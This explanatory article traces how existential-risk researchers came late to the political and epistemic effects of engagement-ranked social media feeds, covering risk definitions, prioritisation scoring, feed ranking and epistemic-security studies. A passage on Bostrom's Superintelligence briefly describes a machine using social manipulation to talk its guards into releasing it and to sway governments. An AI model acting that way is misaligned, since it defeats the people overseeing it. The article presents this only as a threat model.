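# Existential-risk researchers' late attention to the political and epistemic effects of social media

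## The field, its definitions and the rise of ranked feeds

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic or an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. The field took shape in the first two decades of this century, mostly in a few small institutes and internet forums. Over the same years, the large social media companies stopped showing posts in chronological order and began ranking them by how strongly users would react. Existential-risk researchers published little about that change until after the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. By then, many other people were blaming social media for political hostility, false news and foreign manipulation.

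People disagree about whether existential-risk researchers should have paid attention to social media sooner. Some call the delay a mistake, because a society that cannot tell true from false will handle every other danger badly. Others think the researchers were right to spend their limited time on deadlier threats. Still others think ranked feeds mattered mainly as an early, small-scale case of an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. The disagreement depends a good deal on definitions, so those come first.

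### Three kinds of risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. An engineered pandemic that left no survivors would be a clear example. Under this definition, the harm must be permanent. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or ten years of Nazi-style rule over the world, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

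The threshold for a global catastrophic risk is lower than for an existential risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), as quoted by ScienceAlert, sets it at events or processes that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable damage. The Black Death probably qualifies. HuffPost reported that it killed perhaps one in six of all people alive, and the philosopher Toby Ord put the toll between 5 and 14 percent in episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The 1918 influenza falls short on deaths alone, since it killed at most about one person in twenty.

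Usage was looser than these definitions suggest. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this research, applied "global catastrophic risk" to anything bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. A slow decay of public debate could fit that wording but would be unlikely to meet a definition based on deaths. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argued that even the stricter notion is not completely clear, and considered, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value.

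The third term, "risk factor", matters most for social media. A risk factor is a condition that makes existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The EA Forum's entry *Existential risk factor* pairs it with the "security factor", which makes catastrophe less likely. Ord's example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He guesses that ruling out such a war for the next century would reduce total existential risk by about a tenth. He puts the total at one in six, so great power war would account for between one and two percentage points of it, far more than he attributes to asteroids. Risk factors overlap, so their contributions need not sum to the total.

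Ord thought his colleagues had been slow to reason this way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said they saw someone who worked on asteroids as dealing with the real issue, but did not see someone easing tension between the United States and China as one of their own. But he also called the idea of a risk factor dangerous, because almost everything people already value, including education, affects humanity's survival somehow, and a small group that pursued all of it would lose its focus. Both remarks apply to feeds. Hardly anyone argues that a news feed could kill everybody by itself, so the case for studying feeds has to be that they are a large enough risk factor to be worth the time.

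### Who the field was

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to Sandberg's insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), it had only three salaried researchers besides him for its first few years. It held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, made AI a main topic from about 2011, and grew by a third in 2016. Oxford closed it in April 2024. By 2015 the field also included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which worked on the theory of safe AI, and the Future of Life Institute near Boston, which organized an influential AI conference in Puerto Rico that year.

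The institutes and the online forums around them shared so many people, readers and funders that they are best treated as one field. Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future, began at the Oxford institute in November 2006. LessWrong grew out of it and became the main site of the "rationalist" community, whose members try to reason better and worry a great deal about AI. The Effective Altruism Forum served a partly overlapping movement, whose members try to find, through evidence and argument, where money and work do the most good. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) credit effective altruism's growth after 2009 with a large expansion of interest in existential risk and support for studying it. They describe an earlier wave of research with a techno-utopian outlook and a later one that borrows from disaster studies, environmental science and public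 policy.

The existential-risk field was small, and its paid researchers probably numbered in the dozens. .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* found 2,352 people who counted themselves as effective altruists, about three times as many as a year earlier. The survey team recruited wherever it knew effective altruists gathered, so the figure counts respondents, not the whole movement. A fifth of the sample had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. Most respondents were not working on extinction risk, and 37 percent named poverty as the top cause.

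### How the field ranked problems

With so few people, choosing topics was itself a research question. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford institute left many worthy topics to others on purpose, and looked for the places where its own extra effort would add most. Effective altruists turned the same thought into a scoring method. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, created it, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, set out a numerical version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three tests:

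- Scale: how much better would the world be if people solved the whole problem?
- Neglectedness: how few people and how little money are working on it already?
- Solvability: if the effort on it doubled, what fraction of the problem would go away?

Stated as ratios, the three multiply together into the quantity that a donor or job-seeker wants:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

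The middle terms cancel. Because problems differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours scores each test on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so one adds the scores instead of multiplying the quantities. A gap of *d* points in the totals then means a factor of 10 to the power *d*/2. Here are two invented problems:

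| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 12 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Problem B | 10 | 8 | 4 | 22 |

Problem A is ten times as big as Problem B, but B receives about a thousandth of the money. In the 80,000 Hours scoring table, A's neglectedness score of 2 stands for about $10 billion of spending a year, and B's score of 8 for about $10 million. B's total score is therefore four points higher, which means an extra person does about a hundred times as much good working on B.

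80,000 Hours measures scale mainly by the effect on future generations. Its top score, 16, goes to a problem whose solution would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percent, and if a problem does several kinds of harm, only the largest counts. This favors problems that could lead directly to extinction. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that in 2016 the method rated risks from AI over a thousand times higher than health in poor countries. 80,000 Hours does not believe the gaps are that wide. It treats a difference of four points as fairly good evidence that one problem is more pressing, and three or fewer as a close call. It also warns that anyone can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. The same worry about social media could therefore score very differently depending on whether it was called "political polarization", a vast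 subject that many people already worked on, or "the weights inside ranking software", a tiny one in 2015.

### How a feed ranks posts

Those weights belong to a recommender system, which is software that chooses the items a user sees. Engagement ranking is the commonest way to run one on social media: it orders the feed by predicted clicks, comments, shares or time spent. The details differ between companies, but the basic cycle runs like this:

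1. A user opens the app, and the system gathers candidate posts, from friends, from groups and pages the user follows, and often from strangers. There may be hundreds or thousands.
2. For each post, statistical models trained on past behavior estimate the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it, and so on.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that the company's staff have chosen to reflect how much they value that action, and adds up the results.
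4. It sorts the posts by total score and shows the highest first, usually after some further rules have removed banned material or too many posts from one source.
5. It records what the user does next. These records become training data for the models in step 2, and the cycle starts again.

A post's score is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, where each *p* is the chance of an action and each *w* is its weight. For example, a feed might rank two posts about a town's hospital, one that accurately reports the hospital's budget and one that falsely accuses one party's voters of wanting the hospital shut. The probabilities and weights in this example are invented.

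| Action | Weight | Accurate report | Divisive post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Score | | 0.60 | 1.26 |

If every action had a weight of one, the accurate report would rank first, with a score of 0.25 to the divisive post's 0.22. The chosen weights reverse the order and give the divisive post twice the accurate report's score. Nobody at the company has to intend this result. The formula doesn't include whether a post is true or whether the user is glad to have seen it. Step 5 can then strengthen the pattern, because when a user argues under one divisive post, the system raises its estimate of the chance that they will argue under the next, and people who write posts can see what gets a response. Whether any of this changes what users believe is a separate question for experiments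 to test.

Facebook really did give emoji reactions a weight of five. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, the company's formula counted each one as five likes. One employee asked beforehand whether this would produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the posts that drew such reactions were also more likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's headline, with some justice, since "love" and "haha" received the same extra weight as "angry". Techdirt read the result as an unintended consequence. Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero, about four years after it introduced the emoji,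 according to Inverse's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a like*. The same cut in the invented example would still leave the divisive post ahead of the accurate report. Even if every emoji on the divisive post were "angry", its comments and shares would give it a score of 0.86.

The public learned of these weights only in 2021, from leaked documents. A researcher in 2015 could have known that Facebook ranked posts by engagement and worked out the general danger in theory, but had no way to check the weights.

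### Dates

All but the last of the main changes to the platforms came before the public argument about them:

- September 2006: Facebook introduces the News Feed, a single stream of friends' activity.
- 2009: Facebook adds the "like" button and makes a selection of popular posts, in place of the newest, the default view.
- 2012: YouTube begins to favor videos that keep people watching over videos that merely attract clicks.
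- February 2016: Twitter starts to place ranked tweets at the top of a timeline that had run newest first. Facebook releases its five emoji reactions in the same month.
- January 2018: Facebook announces that it will favor posts that start exchanges between friends and family, under the name "meaningful social interactions".

Ranked feeds had been in wide use for about seven years when four events between 2016 and 2018 made them a political subject. Each event established less than people have inferred from it.

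- June 2016: British voters chose to leave the European Union by 51.9 percent to 48.1, against the advice of their government. The result showed how divided the country was. It contained no evidence about what had moved the voters.
- November 2016: Donald Trump won the US presidency with almost 2.9 million fewer votes than Hillary Clinton. Fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided it. With a margin that thin, almost any influence might have tipped the outcome, which made it easy to blame social media and very hard to prove the charge.
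- September 2017 to February 2018: Facebook disclosed that the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, had bought advertisements and run pages under false American identities, and estimated that its posts may have reached 126 million people. US prosecutors then indicted the agency and 13 Russians. This established that a foreign influence operation, meaning a coordinated and concealed campaign to sway opinion, had run on a large scale for years. Reach is a count of people who may have had a post in their feed, and it leaves open whether any of them changed their minds.
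- March 2018: Newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, held data harvested from Facebook through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million, nearly all of them friends of the people who had taken the quiz. The affair proved that Facebook had let outsiders collect personal data on an enormous scale. It did not prove the firm's sales pitch, that psychological profiles built from such data could steer voters.

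## What was published, and when, from 2002 to 2020

When newspapers broke the Cambridge Analytica story in March 2018, researchers had been writing about existential risk under that name for sixteen years. Their surveys covered asteroids, engineered viruses, hostile machines and world dictatorship, but none of the main surveys before 2016 listed social media as a danger. Several came close to doing so, and together they contained much of the reasoning that people later applied to social media feeds.

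### Lists of dangers, 2002 to 2008

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks predates Facebook, so its omission of social media isn't evidence of neglect. But propaganda, misinformation and political polarization were already old subjects, and the paper doesn't use any of those words either. Bostrom sorted the risks by how they would unfold. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, "crunches" leave people alive but permanently unable to develop further, and "shrieks" and "whimpers" are bad outcomes for the technologically enhanced beings who might come after us. The paper discusses politics mainly in terms of world government. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the planet, then use surveillance or mind control to stay in power permanently. This would be a crunch, which Bostrom thought much less likely than a bang.

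In the paper, Bostrom presented information technology as a remedy. He grouped it with surveillance and intelligence enhancement as technologies to pursue vigorously, because they "can make us smarter individually and collectively". In a footnote he conceded that dictators could misuse surveillance and that enhancement could make evil people more effective, but he included no similar caveat about information technology. His only worry about the media was that films, television and novels favor a good story, so their audiences probably overrate dramatic disasters and underrate dull ones.

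*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) is a reference book of more than 550 pages by specialists in subjects ranging from supervolcanoes to insurance. Its long index has no entry for propaganda, misinformation, social media or the Internet. The one entry under "media" concerns anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they hear. The index also lists "attitude polarization", which refers to a page in a chapter on cognitive biases. There the term describes a laboratory finding that people who read balanced arguments on a political question often end up holding their original view more strongly. The book therefore treats polarization as a flaw in individual judgment that might mislead someone estimating risks, rather than as a condition of a whole society that might create them.

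An index can omit words that appear in the text. "Propaganda" does occur in the book, in a remark about dictatorships that boasted of economic growth while their people starved. The foreword, by the astronomer Martin Rees, also touches on networks. Rees feared that biological and computing expertise would soon be within reach of millions, and asked, "Can the global village cope with its village idiots"? He was thinking of a fanatic who releases a pathogen. He was less worried about how the fanatic came by his beliefs, although he did mention cults that called themselves scientific.

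The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the chapter that bears most on the later debate. He had posted highlights of it on Econlib (2005) eleven months before Facebook opened its News Feed. His subject is totalitarianism, in which a government tries to remake human behavior and controls communication, among much else. People under such a government are afraid to warn of a coming disaster because they would sound disloyal, so the leaders miss dangers that are plain to others. Caplan's example is Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. He therefore argues that an assessment of totalitarianism should include "the indirect cost of amplifying other risks".

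That is a risk-factor argument, made twelve years before Ord's book popularized the term. It is also an argument about public knowledge, since it implies that a society in which bad news cannot spread will handle its other dangers worse. Caplan warned against pushing the argument too far, because a dictatorship that does take a danger seriously can devote enormous resources to it, as Stalin did when he wanted nuclear weapons.

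Caplan was fairly hopeful about communication technology. He wrote that fax machines and photocopiers had weakened the communist dictatorships of Eastern Europe by helping citizens learn how people lived elsewhere and plan opposition. He feared inventions that would solve a dictatorship's problem of succession, such as brain scans to find secret doubters in the party, genetic screening for obedience, or drugs that kept the leader alive indefinitely. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He would raise that to 25 percent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and cut it to 0.1 percent if the number did not fall. He admitted that these were guesses, but he thought imprecision was a poor reason to take social disasters less seriously than asteroids. Anyone who wanted to study social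 media feeds in 2015 could have made the same argument.

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked experts at a July 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 19 percent for human extinction overall, and 5 percent each for extinction caused by superintelligent AI and by weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. The survey listed eight disasters, which were wars, pandemics, weapons and machines, and respondents could add their own. Several added a totalitarian world government, and others added bad crisis management, attacks on "brittle IT-based societies" and "degradation of quality assurance". None of the suggestions that Sandberg and Bostrom reported concerned the media or what the public believes.

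The respondents did consider politics. In remarks about the conference for EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom ranked despotism and several kinds of social and economic collapse high among the catastrophes of the near to medium term. But nobody had connected the way people get their news to any of those outcomes. That omission was reasonable in July 2008, when Facebook's News Feed was less than two years old and not yet ranked by likes, but it became harder to excuse with each later survey.

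### Information hazards and the twelve risks

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm, with examples ranging from the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen to a spoiler for a film. Bostrom had a draft by 2009, the year Facebook added the like button. Near the start of the paper, he set aside harm from false information, such as a false belief that a carcinogenic drug is safe, on the grounds that many of the ways it can happen are obvious. This was a sensible limit for a philosophy paper, but it meant that the field's fullest account of dangerous information deliberately left out misinformation.

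Even so, parts of the paper apply rather well to social media, including a passage on information cascades, in which people copy one another's choices because they cannot see one another's reasons. As an example, Bostrom imagined hundreds of fans driving to a music festival and reaching a junction where vandals had wrecked the signs.

1. Each driver has a hunch about the way, and each hunch has a two-thirds chance of being correct.
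2. The first car turns right, and so does the second.
3. The third driver's hunch favors left. But two hunches outweigh one, so she turns right as well.
4. Every later driver reasons the same way, and the whole crowd turns right.

The chance that the first two drivers were both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, and in that case everybody gets lost. In thick fog, no driver can see the car in front, so each follows a private hunch and about two-thirds of them arrive, because having less information protects the group from a shared mistake.

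A count of likes or shares is a similar signal, since it shows what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Bostrom noted that economists had used cascades to explain fads in finance, medicine and politics, but the early part of the paper, where this model appears, does not apply it to websites. He also described "distraction and temptation hazards". He suggested that television might have an overall effect on human life comparable to that of widespread recreational opiate use, and that future media might "prove enormously addictive". This is close to the complaint about engagement ranking. However, his examples of future media were immersive virtual worlds, although hundreds of millions of people were already scrolling through ranked posts.

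By the next big survey, Facebook had ranked its feed for more than five years. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, with help from much of the field. Bostrom, Ord, Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge center, all appear among the people they thanked. The twelve risks were:

- extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic and global system collapse
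- major asteroid impact and supervolcanoes
- synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and unknown consequences
- future bad global governance

Pamlin and Armstrong excluded a problem if its impact was too limited, if nobody could do anything useful about it, or if other items on their list already covered it. They excluded population growth for the third reason, because they thought it mattered for climate and ecosystems but had no large direct impact. The same objection would have applied to social media in 2015, since the worst that feeds could plausibly do was make war or bad government more likely. A separate chapter on "underlying trends" could have covered such cases. Its four headings were poverty, population growth, technological development and demographic change.

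The choice is odd in one way, because Pamlin and Armstrong did consider indirect effects. They wrote that none of the twelve risks was likely to cause an "infinite impact" directly. They listed each one because it could push social and ecological systems past a threshold, after which the collapse might sustain itself. A reader who accepted that could have asked what else makes societies unstable. A contents page cannot rule out a passing reference to online media, but it shows which topics the authors thought important enough for a heading.

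*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, was the last survey before the votes. It appeared in April 2016, two months before the British referendum. Its main topics were climate change, nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, AI, failed attempts to engineer the climate, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and they did not include online misinformation.

### Manipulation and outrage in 2014

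Two lines of thought from 2014 come closer to describing social media feeds than any of these lists. The first is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience. He named six abilities that could give a machine decisive power, including "social manipulation". A machine with that ability could recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, or persuade a government to adopt its plans. Bostrom's manipulator has a strategy and is far cleverer than the people it deceives, whereas the ranking systems of 2014 had no strategy and did not understand the content they ranked. They affected people through repetition, on a larger scale than any orator had. Readers who relied on *Superintelligence* to understand machine persuasion therefore had little reason to look for danger in ranking systems.

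The second line of writing appeared on the rationalist blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Politics Is the Mind-Killer* (2007) that people treat political arguments as soldiers and defend any that support their side. He advised writers to avoid political examples when they could. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, instead wrote about politics at length. *I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup* (September 2014) drew on experiments by the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood, who had found that Americans discriminated against members of the opposing party at least as strongly as they did by race. The post described this affective polarization to rationalist readers two years before Trump's election.

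In December 2014, Alexander published *The Toxoplasma of Rage*, which tried to explain why activists and journalists so often choose a doubtful case over clearer ones to represent a serious problem. He answered that everyone agrees about a clear case and then stops discussing it, while a doubtful case splits the audience. One side defends it to prove loyalty, the other attacks it, and each attack gives the first side something new to be angry about. The title refers to a parasite that passes from rats to cats and back, as a piece of outrage passes between hostile groups. Bloggers and editors who follow their readers' clicks will bring this about even if nobody wants it.

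This closely resembles the worry about engagement ranking. In Alexander's account, people select and share the material themselves, and software that ranked posts by comments would do the same thing faster. He drew many of his examples from Tumblr, a blogging site where users reposted what made them angry. But he presented the problem as a misfortune of public life, and did not argue that it threatened civilization or that the existential-risk institutes should study it.

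Nobody in the field named social media feeds as a catastrophic risk in any of these works. Caplan had argued that a failure of public knowledge can amplify other dangers, Bostrom had modeled crowds misled by one another's choices, and Alexander had explained how outrage spreads without anybody planning it. These ideas appeared in separate texts, and connecting them would have required someone interested in ranking software.

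### Warnings from outside, 2011 to 2014

People outside the field were already writing about that software. Eli Pariser, a political activist who had led the campaigning group MoveOn, published *The Filter Bubble* in May 2011. He had noticed that posts from his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed. Facebook was filtering them out, without telling him, because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. Google had begun to personalize search results for all its users in December 2009, so two people could get different results for the same search. Pariser argued that each user would end up with a different set of agreeable information, unable to see what was missing, and that citizens with no shared facts would struggle to govern themselves.

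He was right that hidden ranking would become a political issue, but less accurate about what it would favor. He expected feeds to become too friendly and to bury wars and poverty, because people "like" pleasant things more readily than painful ones. Six years later, Facebook was giving an angry reaction five times the weight of a like. The book is about companies and their customers, and its central argument does not cover foreign governments posing as those customers' neighbors.

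In September 2012 Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues, some of them Facebook employees, published *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. About 600,000 users saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder. The researchers then checked a sample of users against public voting records. They detected an effect on turnout only from the reminder with pictures, which they estimated brought out about 340,000 extra voters, most of them friends of people who had seen it.

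The effect on any one user was tiny, and the experiment tested turnout, not persuasion. Both points limit what it can show about 2016. It did establish that a company could get hundreds of thousands more people to vote with a small change to a page. The researchers presented this as good news for civic participation. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain described the danger in a *New Republic* article of June 2014. He pointed out that Facebook could guess its users' politics, so it could show the reminder only to supporters of the candidate it preferred, and nobody outside the company would know.

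In January 2013 the World Economic Forum gave a chapter of its *Global Risks* report to "digital wildfires". This was the warning closest to the field's own language, since it treated "massive digital misinformation" as a global risk and discussed it alongside dangers to health and the climate. The field knew the *Global Risks* reports, which have an index entry in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 volume. One of the chapter's examples was a false tweet during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 that the floor of the New York Stock Exchange had flooded. The chapter identified two dangerous situations: tense moments, when a falsehood can do its damage before it is corrected, and groups of like-minded people, where a correction may convince no one.

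Both observations have held up well. But the Forum was mainly concerned with how fast users pass things on, and gave much less attention to the software that decides what they see. Its typical wildfire was a sudden outbreak set off by a mistake, a joke or a malicious user, quite unlike the Internet Research Agency's campaign, which ran for years under false names.

The last of these warnings came in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, which reported an experiment that caused a scandal. For one week in January 2012 they had altered the feeds of 689,003 users. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, others saw fewer with negative words, and control groups had posts removed at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive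 word in every thousand they wrote. The reverse happened when users saw fewer negative posts.

The effect on word choice was small, and word choice is a weak measure of mood. The public argument was mostly about consent, because Facebook had experimented on people without asking them. Few critics dwelt on Facebook's ordinary ranking, which altered everyone's feed every day with no control group and no published results. In 2014, the paper by Kramer and his colleagues was new evidence that the order of a feed can change behavior. They did not study politics, so it is not evidence that feeds change votes.

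### The field's turn, 2018 to 2020

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, fifteen months after Trump's election, was the existential-risk institutes' first prominent treatment of the subject. Its 26 authors included researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, and it covered threats to politics, such as automated propaganda, alongside threats to computers and physical safety. In November 2018 Yudkowsky asked on LessWrong whether clickbait was making people worse at thinking. A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2019 argued that aligning recommender systems deserved to be a cause in its own right.

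Two publications in 2020 completed the field's shift toward this subject. Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March, made risk factors a systematic part of the field's reasoning, although his list of estimated risks did not include the state of public knowledge. In October, a group led from Cambridge published a report on epistemic security, the first long work from the field devoted entirely to a society's ability to form reliable beliefs.

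| Date | Inside the field | Outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom counts information technology among the remedies | |
| 2008 | Bostrom and Cirkovic include Caplan on totalitarianism as an amplifier of other risks; Sandberg and Bostrom list eight disasters, none about media | |
| 2011 | Bostrom sets harm from false information aside | Pariser warns about hidden personalization |
| September 2012 | | Bond, Fowler and colleagues show that a Facebook message raised turnout |
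| January 2013 | | The World Economic Forum calls mass online misinformation a global risk |
| June 2014 | | Kramer and colleagues show that altering a feed changes what users write; Zittrain warns of selective voting reminders |
| 2014 | Bostrom on persuasion by future machines; Alexander on outrage | |
| February 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong list twelve risks, none about media | |
| April 2016 | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues survey the main risks, again without media | |
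| February 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | |
| May 2019 | Forum proposal on recommender systems | |
| 2020 | *The Precipice*; Cambridge report on epistemic security | |

### How late was it?

The length of the delay depends on which publications mark its start and end. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came six years and nine months after Pariser's *The Filter Bubble*. But propaganda was only one of the report's concerns, and it dealt with deliberate attackers, whereas Pariser had written about the ordinary working of feeds. The Cambridge report is a better marker for sustained work, and it came nearly nine and a half years after Pariser's book. Someone who thinks that book was too far from catastrophic risk to count could start with the World Economic Forum in January 2013, seven years and nine months before the Cambridge report.

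"Seven to nine years" is therefore a fair summary of how far the field lagged behind the first outside warnings, but the field looks less late when compared with other experts. Scattered specialists had been early. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who could choose all their own news would stop meeting opposing views. In *The Net Delusion* (2011), the writer Evgeny Morozov described how authoritarian governments used the Internet for propaganda, while many commentators were crediting it with the Arab uprisings. The same year, computer scientists at Indiana University reported that fake Twitter accounts had imitated grassroots support during the 2010 US elections. The journalist Adrian Chen profiled the Internet Research Agency in *The New York Times Magazine* in June 2015, more than two years before Facebook disclosed the agency's advertisements.

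Most other experts took up the subject when the public did. A committee of the British Parliament opened its inquiry into fake news in January 2017. That spring, the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow published their widely cited paper on fake news in the 2016 election. In March 2018, a month after *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published a large study which found that false news traveled faster than true news on Twitter. Even Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, which had all the data, said days after Trump's victory that it was "a pretty crazy idea" to think fake news on the site had influenced the result.

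The field's first substantial publication came about a year after the earliest responses from others, and around the same time as some of the best-known research. Its first sustained work lagged by two to three years. This record is ordinary for an academic field, but somewhat disappointing for researchers who had set out to notice large dangers before others did.

In the field's defense, none of the outsiders between 2011 and 2014 argued that feeds could contribute to human extinction or a permanent collapse. Pariser feared for democracy, and the World Economic Forum feared for markets and public order. It was up to existential-risk researchers to determine whether such damage also raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, and nobody else had done so before they took up the question.

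## The view that neglect was a mistake: epistemic security

People who call the field's delay a mistake usually start with how societies handle crises in general, then turn to social media. Whatever the danger, someone has to notice it, others have to believe the warning, officials have to choose a response, and much of the public may have to follow instructions. At each step, people have to tell good information from bad. If they lose that ability, they will get worse at handling pandemics, wars and accidents with new technology alike.

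Elizabeth Seger, a philosopher of science who has written several of the main works on this view, presented it to a general audience in *Exploring epistemic security* in 2022. She asked readers to imagine a text message that warns of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest big city. Newspapers have reported tension between nuclear powers for months, so the warning is plausible. Frightened posts fill social media, but bots may have written many of them. The recipient's first thought is that the message could be fake, and there is no way to find out, so the warning fails even if it is genuine.

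Seger thinks that in some respects the world is more epistemically secure than ever, because science has produced vaccines and a way to deflect asteroids, and modern networks can spread good advice within minutes. She sees a problem in how people decide what to believe. When short of time, they judge a claim by whether many others, or people close to them, seem to believe it. These shortcuts usually work, but bots can make a claim look popular, and deepfakes can make it seem to come from someone trusted. The drivers in Bostrom's story of the wrecked road signs got lost in much the same way, though no enemy misled them. Deepfakes also help liars dismiss real evidence. Seger mentions a Malaysian cabinet minister who escaped blame after claims that a video of him was fake.

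False information can also start a crisis. In 2017, two men shouted at each other on an Underground platform at Oxford Circus in London, false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter, and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded. Nobody planned that panic, but Seger worries that someone could plan one, and that financial markets would be a tempting target because they react strongly to fear. A government might also use loud warnings about one danger to distract its rivals from another.

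Ord's estimates show why this could matter for existential risk. Suppose better public knowledge would cut every part of his one-in-six total by 3 percent, a figure invented for this example. The total would fall by half a percentage point, fifty times Ord's estimate for all natural risks combined. On those numbers, a field that had people studying supervolcanoes should also have had some studying how the public learns about danger. But nobody has measured the actual reduction, and social media would account for only part of it.

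### The 2020 study

Seger led the work on *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a Cambridge report published in October 2020. The project brought together the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (which does research for the British military). It built on an earlier series of workshops, whose participants included Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology.

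They called a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Because the definition concerns processes, a secure society can still hold false beliefs, for example about a new disease, as long as it has good ways of finding out the truth.

As CSER describes the method, the organizers gathered professionals with an interest in misinformation, information technology or crisis response, and the group invented six crises:

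- a global health crisis
- a character assassination
- a state campaign of fake news
- an economic collapse
- xenophobic ethnic cleansing
- "epistemic babble", in which ordinary people can no longer tell truth from fiction

For each crisis, the participants drew a map of the groups involved and how each affected the others. On the map of the health crisis, red marked the adversaries, blue marked the people trying to contain the disease, and green marked the public and others caught up in it. The participants looked for weak points in the red and blue systems and used yellow to mark where somebody could intervene. They also used "red-teaming", working through a crisis from the attacker's side.

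The same four trends appeared across the maps. First, adversaries and people who blunder can interfere with public decisions more easily than before. Second, people's attention is scarce, so an urgent message may not reach everyone who needs it, and publishers trade accuracy for attention. Third, insular communities that reject contrary information form quickly and last, and their strong sense of identity drives groups further apart. Fourth, software that writes or selects text makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. The second and fourth trends describe engagement ranking fairly well.

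This method is good for finding ways things could go wrong, but it cannot show how often they do. People interested in misinformation will find weaknesses in any society when an organizer asks them to look. The participants did not compare the present with an earlier period, so the trends they describe are informed judgments rather than measurements.

Seger and her colleagues made seven recommendations. The first was to deter people from spreading falsehoods, and CSER's examples were penalties for those who do so knowingly and fines for information organizations that skip minimum fact-checking. The second was to help people recognize trustworthy sources, perhaps with a certificate for those that take all practicable care. The third was to "signal boost" reliable information by borrowing practices such as replication from science and standards of evidence from law. The fourth was to watch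 for hostile activity at times of tension. The other three were to build the capacity for mapping and red-teaming, to line up expert advisers before a crisis, and to fund research groups. They warned governments against treating the threats as a checklist, because a measure against one could worsen another.

### The threshold argument

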